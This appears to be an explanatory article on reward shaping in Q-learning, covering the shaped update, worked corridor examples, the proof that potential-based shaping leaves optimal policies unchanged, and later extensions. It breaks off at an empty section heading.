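# Shaping rewards in Q-learning: how an added reward term speeds up learning and when it changes the goal

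## How a shaping reward enters the Q-learning update

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Q-learning, one of its best-known methods, keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and chooses actions by those estimates. In reward shaping, the designer adds small rewards for apparent progress to the reward the task itself provides, so that the learner gets some feedback before it first reaches the goal.

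A shaping reward can speed up learning. But the learner maximises all the reward it receives, including the shaping reward, so it may become very good at earning the shaping reward and poor at the task. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, called shaping "powerful but precarious". Both the benefit and the risk depend on a single term added to the Q-learning update, so the formula comes first.

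### The ordinary update

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a reward for every such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The reward in the model is the environment reward, written r, and it defines the task, since the right behaviour is whatever collects the most of it. Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 one step later, and as 0.81 one step after that.

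A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the largest expected total discounted reward. Anyone who knew all the transition probabilities and rewards could compute the best policy directly, but a Q-learner has only its experience. Each step of that experience consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′.

Out of this experience it builds Q-values. Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In the simplest version of the method the estimates sit in a table, with one entry for every pair of state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, credit Watkins with introducing Q-learning in 1989. The rule changes one entry of the table after each step:

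Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The first two terms in the bracket add the reward received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as currently listed in the table. Their sum is a new estimate of the action's value. (The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in s′, and it is zero if the episode has ended.) Subtracting the old estimate Q(s,a) gives an error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the learner corrects at once, so at α = 0.5 the entry moves halfway to the new estimate. This is called a temporal-difference update because the error is the difference between two estimates made at successive times.

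The learner needs a separate method for choosing actions, since the update rule does not specify one. Many Q-learners use ε-greedy choice: with probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, breaking ties at random, and with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. It needs the random moves because it cannot correct the value of an action it never takes. Wiewiora points out that ε-greedy choice depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Adding 100 to every Q-value in a state, for example, does not change the learner's behaviour there.

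If the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct values. The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes, and with some rewards convergence is very slow.

### A corridor with one reward

A corridor has five cells in a row. The learner starts each episode in cell 2 and can step left or right, except in cell 1, where it can only step right. Cell 5 is the goal, and entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. We set γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and all Q-values start at 0. The reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero or constant almost everywhere and most steps give the learner no information.

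In the first episode, every update before the final step gives 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0, so the two directions stay tied and the learner moves at random. From cell 2, it takes 15 steps on average to reach a goal three steps away. The final step raises the Q-value of stepping right from cell 4 from 0 to 0.5. The Q-values for cells 2 and 3 are still zero, although the learner passed through both. In the second episode, the step from cell 3 into cell 4 is the first to reach a cell with a Q-value above zero, so the Q-value of stepping right from cell 3 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. In the third episode, the Q-value of stepping right from cell 2 rises to about 0.10. Ignoring exploratory moves, the first four episodes take 15, 9, 5 and 3 steps on average.

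The value of the goal spreads backwards by about one state per visit, and only after the learner has first reached the goal by chance. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, likewise separate the difficulty of finding a first solution to a task with delayed reward from that of then converging on the best one. Both difficulties grow with the length of the corridor. A random walk from one end to the other takes 16 steps on average in a corridor of five cells and 10,000 in a corridor of 101.

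The textbook's chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* includes a maze with 47 states, four actions, and a reward of 1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. Plain Q-learning, with ε = 0.1, took about 1,700 steps to finish its first episode, though the shortest route takes 14, and about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. Halfway through the second episode, it had learned only the last step of the route.

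The same experiment is a reason not to credit shaping with too much, because there are other ways to speed up the slow backward spread of values. When the learner stored the transitions it had seen and rehearsed 50 random ones after every real step, it needed three episodes instead of 25. Sutton and Barto also describe multi-step methods, in which one reward at the end of an episode raises the values of the last two, three or more states together. But rehearsal did not shorten the first episode, which took 1,700 steps regardless, because the learner had nothing useful to rehearse yet. An extra reward can help most during this initial blind search.

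### The shaped update

Shaping puts one more term in the bracket:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + F(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The shaping reward F(s,a,s′) is a number that depends on the learner's previous state, the action it took and the state it reached. Many authors omit the action and write F(s,s′). A positive F encourages a transition and a negative F discourages it. The other symbols keep their roles, but the table entries now estimate the discounted sum of r + F, so a learner that acts on them pursues that sum. The formula doesn't limit the size of F or prevent it from being wrong.

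A common way to construct F starts from a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it seems. The shaping reward is then the discounted change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same γ as in the update. In the corridor an obvious Φ is minus the distance to the goal.

| Cell | Φ | F for a step right | F for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.3 | (no such step) |
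| 2 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 5 (goal) | 0 | (episode over) | (episode over) |

When the learner is in cell 2 and every Q-value is 0, a step right gives r = 0 and F = 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2, so its Q-value moves to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. A step left gives F = 0.9 × (−4) − (−3) = −0.6, so its Q-value moves to −0.3. After trying both, the learner prefers right to left, even though it has never seen the goal. One step in either direction would be enough to produce this preference, since 0.6 is above the other action's initial 0 and −0.3 is below it.

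Cells 3 and 4 work the same way, so without exploratory moves the learner takes at most one wrong step from each cell. Its first episode lasts 6 steps on average instead of 15, and every later one lasts 3. Four episodes therefore take 15 steps on average, compared with 32 without shaping.

On the direct route from cell 2, the learner collects shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, a discounted total of 3.0. The goal's own reward, discounted over the same route, adds only 0.81, so most of the learner's return comes from shaping rather than from the task. Whether shaping helps also depends on Φ increasing toward the goal. If the designer mistakenly sets Φ to the distance from the goal instead of its negative, a step right from cell 2 gives a shaping reward of −1.2, a step left gives 0.6, and the learner heads for the dead end.

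Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping of this potential-based form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An arbitrary F has no such guarantee. Wiewiora warns that the learner can settle on a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards but suboptimal for the original task. In the standard example, a learner steered a simulated bicycle in circles to collect the same shaping reward repeatedly.

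### Who supplies F

A person usually writes F by hand, using knowledge of the task. A natural first choice is a potential based on distance to the goal, but this ignores what lies on the way. In a grid where a cell with a penalty of −1 sits next to the goal, a state nearer the goal can be worth less than one farther away, and a distance-based potential ranks the two wrongly. A designer can't be expected to supply a perfect potential. With one, the agent could always step to the most promising neighbouring state and would not need reinforcement learning.

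A planning program can help define the potential function by solving a simplified version of the task. The potential of a state then rises with the number of plan steps the agent has completed when it reaches that state.

A potential function can also come from demonstrations. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, used YouTube videos of running to train a simulated two-legged body. They noted by hand where the runner's knees and feet were relative to the pelvis, four times per half step, and defined a potential that rose as the simulated limbs came closer to those positions. Their learner used neural networks instead of a table, but the shaping term has the same form. Video suits a potential function because Φ needs only states, and a video shows where the limbs are but not the muscle commands that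 put them there.

The agent can also learn F from earlier tasks. Konidaris and Barto give the example of a robot that has to find a heat source in one building after another. The maps differ, so Q-values from one building are no use in the next. But a temperature reading means the same thing in every building, so the robot can learn to predict reward from its readings and use the prediction to guide its search in a new one. They proposed this because they were dissatisfied with shaping by hand, which takes a lot of design effort, makes the agent less autonomous and may alter the optimal solution. Learning F saves some of that effort, but someone must still choose the sensors and the training tasks.

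### What else goes by the name

Designers facing a sparse reward often rewrite the environment reward, which resembles shaping but doesn't add a separate term F. Sutton and Barto recount a study by Reddy and colleagues in which a simulated glider learned to soar on rising air. The first reward was the altitude gained, given at the end of an episode, with a large penalty for touching the ground and zero at all other times. An episode lasted two and a half minutes in one-second steps, so the glider made up to 150 decisions for one piece of feedback, and learning failed. After some experimenting, the researchers replaced this reward with one that combined the speed and acceleration of the vertical wind at every step, and learning succeeded.

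The glider case is good evidence that denser feedback helps, but weaker evidence about shaping in the strict sense, because the update no longer included the original reward. When F is a separate term, r stays in the update, and the designer can train on r + F and judge the result by r alone.

A curriculum changes the task but not the reward, starting with an easy version and raising the difficulty in stages. *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000) uses "shaping" for a method of this sort. In MDP terms, changing the physics alters the transition probabilities but not the Q-learning update. Konidaris and Barto treat curricula and added rewards as separate techniques that share a name. They object that a curriculum eases an agent into one task but does not generally help it with the next.

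The confusion comes from the origin of the word. The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced shaping as a way of training animals to do things they would almost never do unprompted. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its box, he first gave it food for turning slightly towards the spot. He then withheld the food until the bird moved towards the spot, then until its head came forward, and finally until its beak made contact. The trainer stops rewarding early approximations as better ones appear, whereas a typical F adds the same reward for a given transition at the end of training as at the start. In that respect, Skinner's procedure is more like a curriculum than like the extra term in the Q-learning update.

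Robot researchers adopted the term "shaping" in the 1990s. Matarić (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, treated shaping as the design of a richer reward function. She worked with a group of four mobile robots that learned to forage, and used "progress estimators" to reward them for progress before they had completed a task. This is close to the modern shaping reward F. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, trained simulated and real robots with a learning classifier system (a population of condition-action rules that a genetic algorithm revises) rather than Q-learning. They got their best results when the agent's architecture and the training strategy both matched the structure of the target behaviour. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their 1998 book, Shalizi traces their use of "shaping" and the vocabulary of reinforcement to Skinner. In this line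 of work, the robot learned from evaluations produced by a purpose-written program, which *Incremental Robot Shaping* calls the Reinforcement Program. It was not yet standard to separate the reward that defines the task from the reward that assists learning, a distinction needed to ask whether the assistance has changed the task.

### The claim that shaping scales

Most of this work is motivated by the claim that shaping helps reinforcement learning scale to harder problems, not only that it speeds up a corridor task. "Harder" can mean several things, and a result can support the claim in one sense without supporting it in the others.

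In the most modest interpretation, shaping improves sample efficiency, meaning that the learner needs less experience to reach a given level of performance on the same task. The corridor result of 15 steps against 32 is an example. The improvement matters a great deal when the experience comes from a physical robot, but less when it comes from a simulator that can generate it very easily.

Widening the corridor into a hall a thousand cells across, with a goal at the far end, leaves the goal no farther away but gives the table far more entries and the learner far more places to wander. Past a certain size, a table becomes impractical and the learner needs a function, such as a neural network, that estimates Q-values for states it has never visited. The shaping reward F must then be useful in states its designer never considered. Wiewiora thought potential-based shaping might particularly benefit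 an agent with a restricted representation of the state, because Φ can be any function of the full state, but he left the analysis of that case to future research.

The claim may also refer to longer tasks, with more steps between the start and the reward. If the learner is 20 cells from the goal in the corridor, with the same Φ and γ = 0.9, a step right gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−19) + 20 = 2.9, and a step left gives 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. Both are positive, so whichever direction the learner tries first gets a higher Q-value than the one it has not tried. A greedy learner that first steps left will therefore choose left again when it next stands in that cell. This happens at any distance above nine cells, or above 99 cells if γ is raised to 0.99. The best policy is still to walk right, as the proof shows, and exploration will eventually correct the Q-values, but the longer task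 has removed the early guidance that F was added to provide.

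## Proofs about which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell, proves that if a shaping reward has the potential-based form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a policy is optimal for r + F exactly when it is optimal for r alone. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any potential function Φ the designer chooses, and it is why walking right stays the best policy in the long corridor. The paper also proves that for every F without this form, there is some task in which adding F changes the best policy.

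### Why the potential cancels

Write Q*(s,a) for the correct Q-value, the number that the learner's estimate should approach. The correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]

E is the average over the next states the action may lead to. The bracket contains the same new estimate as the Q-learning update, so the equation describes a table whose values the updates no longer raise or lower on average.

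Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right it can go inside the average, because s is already known:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]

Then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again. The copy with the minus sign can move inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The two middle terms add up to F. Q* − Φ appears both on the left and inside the maximum, so this line is the Bellman equation for the task with reward r + F. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) is the optimal Q-value in the shaped task.

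Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state, so the best action stays the same. In cell 2 of the five-cell corridor, the correct Q-values without shaping are 0.81 for a step right and 0.66 for a step left. Since Φ is −3 there, shaping raises them to 3.81 and 3.66.

Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the expected return of every fixed policy starting at s. A policy that is 0.1 short of the best return in the shaped task is therefore also 0.1 short in the original task, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

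The algebra also gives an ideal potential. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, then the best return in the shaped task is zero from every state. In the corridor, these potentials are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4, and zero for the goal. A step right from cell 2 then earns exactly 0 and a step left earns about −0.15, so the agent can choose the best action from the immediate reward alone. A designer will rarely know these values but can try to approximate them.

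### Adding up the shaping along a path

A second argument adds up F along a path. Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next one contributes γ times γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the +γΦ(s₁) from the step before. Each intermediate potential disappears in this way, which leaves

total discounted shaping = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

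If the path ends at a goal with potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the path never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γ^N shrinks towards zero. This number depends only on the starting state, so no later action can change it.

On the direct route from cell 2, the discounted shaping rewards are 1.2, 0.99 and 0.81. They add up to 3, which is −Φ(cell 2). Other behaviour from the same cell collects the same total:

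| Behaviour from cell 2 | Discounted shaping | Discounted environment reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| Back to cell 1, then to the goal | 3.00 | 0.66 | 3.66 |
| Pacing between cells 1 and 2 for ever | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Only the environment reward separates the three rows, so it alone decides which behaviour is best.

A loop can earn a positive shaping reward. People sometimes explain why the best policy is unchanged by claiming that a loop earns none, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this claim is too strong. Going from cell 2 to cell 1 and back earns −0.6 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.57. But the loop also delays everything after it by two steps, so the shaping total of 3 still available from cell 2 is now worth only 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. The two amounts add up to 3, the same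 total as without the loop, so a learner can't raise its return by going round the way the bicycle rider could.

### Every other F fails somewhere

To prove the other half of the theorem, we need to find, for each F that is not potential-based, a task in which adding F changes the best policy. For tasks with a terminal state, a short construction is enough. Suppose actions a and b both lead from s to s′, but F is larger for a by Δ. We then make b's environment reward Δ/2 higher than a's. Action b is better by Δ/2 without shaping, but a is better by Δ/2 once F is added.

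If F ignores the action, compare two routes from a state s₁ to the terminal state. One goes straight there and collects F(s₁,end). The other passes through s₂ and collects F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,end). If these amounts differ, an environment reward that favours the less heavily shaped route by half the difference again makes shaping reverse the choice. If they are equal for every pair of states, then

F(s₁,s₂) = F(s₁,end) − γF(s₂,end)

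and this is the potential-based form with Φ(s) = −F(s,end). An F can escape the construction only by being potential-based.

The construction fixes F first, then chooses transitions and an environment reward for which adding F changes the best policy. Another F may therefore still be harmless in a designer's particular task. Ng, Harada and Russell allow for this in the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where they write that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP.

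In the corridor, a flat bonus for each step right, with nothing deducted for a step left, can change the best policy or leave it unchanged, depending on its size. From cell 4, the learner can enter the goal, or it can pace between cells 4 and 3 forever and collect the bonus on every second step. With a bonus of 1, pacing brings about 4.7 and entering the goal brings 2, so the best policy never finishes the task. With a bonus of 0.1, pacing brings 0.47 and entering the goal brings 1.1, so the best policy is the same as without shaping. But the smaller bonus is safe only because the goal's reward is large enough. If that reward were 0.3 instead of 1, entering the goal would bring 0.4, which is less than pacing brings. A designer therefore has to know these numbers to choose a safe flat bonus, but doesn't need them when using a potential.

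In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) notes that the best policy also cannot change if a task never ends and the average of F over the next states is the same constant for every state and action. Checking that average requires the transition probabilities. When writing code, it is easy to leave out the discount factor by mistake and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which Grześ notes is outside the guarantee when the task has discounting.

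According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential shaping is the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies, even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of safe changes for one completely specified task, and that set is much wider. Roughly, the designer may pick any value for each state and then any rewards under which the task's optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it. The two results are consistent because the wider set also depends on the environment reward, which helps determine which actions are optimal. The learner is still trying to find those actions, and a designer who already knows them has little need for shaping. Without that knowledge, potentials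 are close to the only safe choice.

### Where an episode stops

The path sum leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which vanishes only if the path never ends or ends where the potential is zero. It vanishes in the corridor because the goal there has potential zero. Grześ gives an example where the remaining term changes the best policy. From a state with potential zero, an agent can step to either of two goals. The first has an environment reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first goal brings 1000γ and entering the second brings 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first goal, even though the second has the higher environment reward.

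Even with a single goal, subtracting 5 from every potential in the corridor changes the best policy, though the subtraction may look harmless because F is a difference. The goal's potential becomes −5, so reaching it on the Nth step brings γ^(N−1) from the environment but leaves −5γ^N of shaping uncancelled. With γ = 0.9, the shaping penalty is 4.5 times the environment's reward. Arriving therefore produces a net loss, and the best policy is to stay out of the goal forever.

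Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final transition. This doesn't work, because the sum of shaping rewards then stops one step sooner and the potential of the state before the goal remains in the total. He proves that setting the final state's potential to zero and calculating F for the last step as usual fixes the problem. High potentials on the way to the end then lead to a large deduction on the last step, and low ones to a large bonus. The 1999 paper's corollary for undiscounted tasks already requires zero potential at the absorbing state that ends the task, and assumes that every policy eventually reaches that state.

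Grześ also analyses the problem as a linear program, an optimisation in which the unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. In a never-ending discounted task, the total contribution of shaping is minus the average potential of the starting states. This amount doesn't depend on the unknowns, so shaping cannot affect their best values. In an undiscounted task with several goals, the contribution also includes each goal's potential multiplied by the probability of ending there. Giving all the goals the same potential would be harmless in that case but not with discounting, since γ^N times a constant changes how much an early arrival is worth.

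Time limits make the condition easy to break without noticing. Many experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. If corridor episodes stop after two steps, a learner that starts in cell 2 finishes either in cell 4 or back in cell 2. The leftover term is −0.81 in the first case and −2.43 in the second, so ending in cell 4 gives a return 1.62 higher, although the environment gives no reward in either case. Here the error favours progress, but a misleading potential would favour the wrong place just as strongly. Grześ's rule is to treat the potential as zero in the state where a trajectory stops, even if that state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it.

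The rule matters when the learner treats the time limit as a true ending and gives the last state a value of zero. A Q-learner can instead keep γ max Q(s′,a′) in its final update, because the task would have continued. It then estimates values for the task without a time limit, so the Bellman argument applies with the ordinary potential.

### Potentials that change during learning

The original theorem assumes that Φ is the same throughout training. Designers often want to revise it, for example because the learner's own experience has shown which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the potential current at each end of the step:

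F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Here Φ_t is the potential when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{t+1} is the potential when it arrives in s′. The next step's shaping reward subtracts Φ_{t+1}(s′), so the terms cancel as before.

Suppose the designer raises the potential of cell 3 from −2 to −1.5 while the learner is stepping into it from cell 2. The correct shaping reward for that step is 0.9 × (−1.5) + 3 = 1.65. The next step earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1.5 = 0.6, and the last one earns 1.0. Discounted, these are 1.65, 0.54 and 0.81, which add up to 3 as they should. If the program instead used cell 3's old potential on arrival and its new one on departure, the first step would earn 1.2 and the total would be 2.55, which is 0.45 too little.

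Bahrpeyma, whose framework covers many kinds of changing rewards, sets out the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged. In a continuing task, the potentials must stay within common limits over all states and times. In an episodic task, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions, and is usually set to zero. The potential must also be known when the learner needs it. A learner that replays stored transitions may violate this condition if it keeps the departure potential it recorded but computes the arrival potential from a later version of Φ. The cancellation then fails because the two values come from different times.

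The learner can avoid the mismatch by recomputing both potentials from the current Φ, so that each rehearsal uses ordinary static shaping. But each revision of Φ produces a new shaped task with the same best policies but different Q-values. The invariance theorem does not establish whether the learner's estimates will catch up with these changing Q-values.

Bahrpeyma is stricter than many users of the method about potentials built from the learner's own value estimates, which depend on more than the state and the time. He argues that the shaped problem is a proper MDP only if its states include the learner's internal quantities, and that invariance over this much larger state space does not imply invariance in the original task. He presents this as his own analysis, not as part of the 2012 theorem. The path sum still cancels for such potentials when the program pairs them correctly, so his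 objection is more a limit on what the proof covers than a counterexample.

### Potentials over actions

Some advice is about actions rather than places. An expert may know that the learner should step right in cell 2 without being able to say how promising cell 2 is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to cover this case in 2003. Their look-ahead form of shaping is

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

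where a′ is the action the learner takes next. The sum along a path cancels as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s,a), which can differ between actions in the same state. The correct Q-values shift by different amounts, and the highest entry in the table may no longer belong to the best action.

In cell 2, the correct values are 0.81 for stepping right and 0.66 for stepping left. If the expert gives stepping right a potential of 1 and stepping left a potential of 0, the shaped values become −0.19 and 0.66. A learner that picks the larger shaped value steps left, which is the worse action and contradicts the expert's advice. The learner must instead choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a), the shaped value plus the potential. The sums are 0.81 and 0.66, so the learner steps right.

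With state potentials, the learner can ignore Φ when it chooses an action, because Φ shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount and so doesn't change which is highest. Action potentials can shift these values by different amounts, so the learner has to correct for Φ whenever it chooses an action from the shaped table. This correction was the central issue in a dispute about a later method.

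### The claim that any advice can be made safe

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues aimed to let an expert write any reward for good behaviour and have the program turn it into a potential, so that the expert would not have to supply one. They argued that potentials can lose information. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement.

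The program learns a second table alongside the Q-values. This table estimates the discounted future sum of the expert's advice reward with its sign reversed, and its current entries serve as a changing potential Φ(s,a) over states and actions. Once the table has settled, Φ(s,a) equals minus the advice reward plus the discounted average of Φ(s′,a′), so γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the advice reward on average.

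They derived that this shaping shifts the Q-values by Φ₀(s,a), the initial potential. If the second table starts at zero, the shift is zero, and the learner can ignore the correction that action potentials normally need. Had this result held, any advice, good or bad, would have left the best policy unchanged.

Their experiments seemed to support it. In a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, the advice rewarded every step right or down. A learner that received this reward directly got worse over time because it found a cycle that kept producing reward. A learner given the same advice in the form of a potential improved much faster than one with no advice. The method also outperformed four alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart, over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

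Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found that the proof was wrong (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The proof had summed the shaping rewards from the first step of training and applied the result to every later step. But a learner in state s at time t sums the shaping rewards from time t onward, which leaves a shift of −Φ_t(s,a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t. Starting the second table at zero removes this shift only for the first state and action the learner visits.

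In the settled case, if the potential-based reward equals the advice reward on average, the learner is maximising the environment reward plus the advice. Adding the advice directly has the same effect, and nobody claims that doing so is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This suggests that a potential-based reward cannot both match any advice reward and keep that guarantee.

The original tests could not have revealed the flaw because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a two-by-two grid with a goal worth 1, giving a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. They used Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates with the value of the next action actually taken instead of the best one. Under such advice, a policy-invariant method should learn slowly but eventually find the shortest route. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to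 the best policy, even with higher initial exploration rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The learner did find the best policy when they added the current potential back at each choice of action.

With good advice, however, the repaired method learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the potential changing during learning. Good advice drives the entries of the second table further below zero. The Q-values still reflect the less negative potentials from earlier updates, so adding the current potential overcorrects and discourages the actions the expert recommended. This lag between the two tables can change the ranking of actions when the potential depends on the action, but not when it depends only on the state, because a change in Φ_t(s) affects every action in the state equally.

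### Advice that fades and bonuses that the learner repays

The replacement that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates ordinary Q-values from the environment reward and keeps the second table separately. When it acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

where the minus sign undoes the reversed sign in the second table. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and the learner acts on Q-values that never contained it.

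This method leaves the best policy unchanged for a much simpler reason than the one in the 1999 theorem. The program eventually stops using the expert, so no added rewards have to cancel. Strictly speaking, the method is not reward shaping, because its update contains no F.

The method passed the tests that the other two had failed. In the small grid, it found the best policy under bad advice. Under good advice it beat the learner without advice, though not by much in such an easy task. It also learned faster than plain Sarsa in the large grid (averaged over 50 runs) and in a version of the pole-balancing task (averaged over 30). However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of the fade to suit the advice. In the small grid, the fade took about 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good wouldn't know which setting to use.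 A poor choice wouldn't change the final policy, but it could waste a lot of training.

Intrinsic motivation refers to rewards that a program generates for itself, usually for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note that these rewards can change the optimal policies. They also note that older potential-based methods often could not accommodate such rewards, because the rewards are complex functions that change with training.

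Their solution, as Bahrpeyma describes it, gives the learner each bonus as usual, then subtracts the full amount, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a three-step episode requires a deduction of 1/0.81, or about 1.23, at the end. The discounted sum of the bonus and the deduction is then zero, whatever the learner did to earn the bonus. A later version by the same group spreads the deductions over the episode, provided that each bonus is deducted only after the learner has received it and is fully deducted by the end.

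These methods need episodes that end, but the group's 2025 method does not. It corrects each bonus with the learner's own value estimates, so that an action that looks worse under the environment reward can't rank above a better one. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. Bahrpeyma reports that the method kept the benefit of the bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. The group's earlier corrections kept the bonuses from changing the best policy, but in this game they did no better than exploration without shaping.

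### Several learners

When several agents learn in the same environment, there may be no single best policy, because each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria when all the agents share one potential function. Lu and colleagues independently proved that each agent may have its own potential function, and that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient for preserving the equilibria.

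The requirement that final states have zero potential also applies when there is more than one agent. Grześ illustrates this with a two-step game for two agents. The first agent begins by choosing between a safe branch, which pays 9 whatever happens next, and a risky branch, which pays 10 if the agents' next actions match and −10 if they don't. The game has equilibria at 10 and at 9. The outcome of −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could have chosen the safe branch. But if the designer gives the final state that pays −10 a large enough potential, and all other states zero, both agents have reason to go there, and shaping has created a new equilibrium. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes it.

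Even when episode endings are handled correctly, invariance guarantees less here than it does for a single learner. A single learner's optimal policies all have the same return, but the two equilibria here have returns of 10 and 9, and the theorem guarantees only that both remain equilibria. A potential that ranks the safe branch higher can draw the first agent there before the pair has learned to match actions, and neither agent can then do better by changing its policy alone. With another potential, or none, the same learners might have reached 10. Shaping can therefore change what the agents end up doing, for better or worse, even though the theorem still holds.

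### What policy invariance does not guarantee

The theorem holds however poorly Φ is chosen. A potential that rises towards the dead end of the corridor still preserves the best policy, even though it first sends the learner the wrong way. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect faster learning. Bahrpeyma separates the two questions and finds that the theory of when shaping preserves the best policy is well developed, while results on learning speed are fewer and apply only to particular constructions. In tabular Q-learning, a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values, which can speed up or slow down learning.

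The invariance theorem describes only the task that the learner faces, so it does not guarantee that the current policy is good. Training always stops after a finite time, often with a neural network in place of the table. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. In the idealised setting, such a constant does not change the ranking of policies if the end of an episode is handled correctly.

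The shaped return can also make an unfinished policy look better than it is. A learner that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever never reaches the goal and has an environment return of zero, yet its shaped return is 3.00, which is 79% of the best possible 3.81.

The proof takes the environment reward as given. If the designer put the goal's reward in the wrong cell, potential-based shaping preserves that mistake, and a well-chosen potential may help the learner reach the wrong cell sooner.

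## Mathematical analyses of how shaping changes learning speed

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values in each state. Whether such a shaping reward speeds up learning therefore depends on whether Φ is a good starting point for the estimates.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

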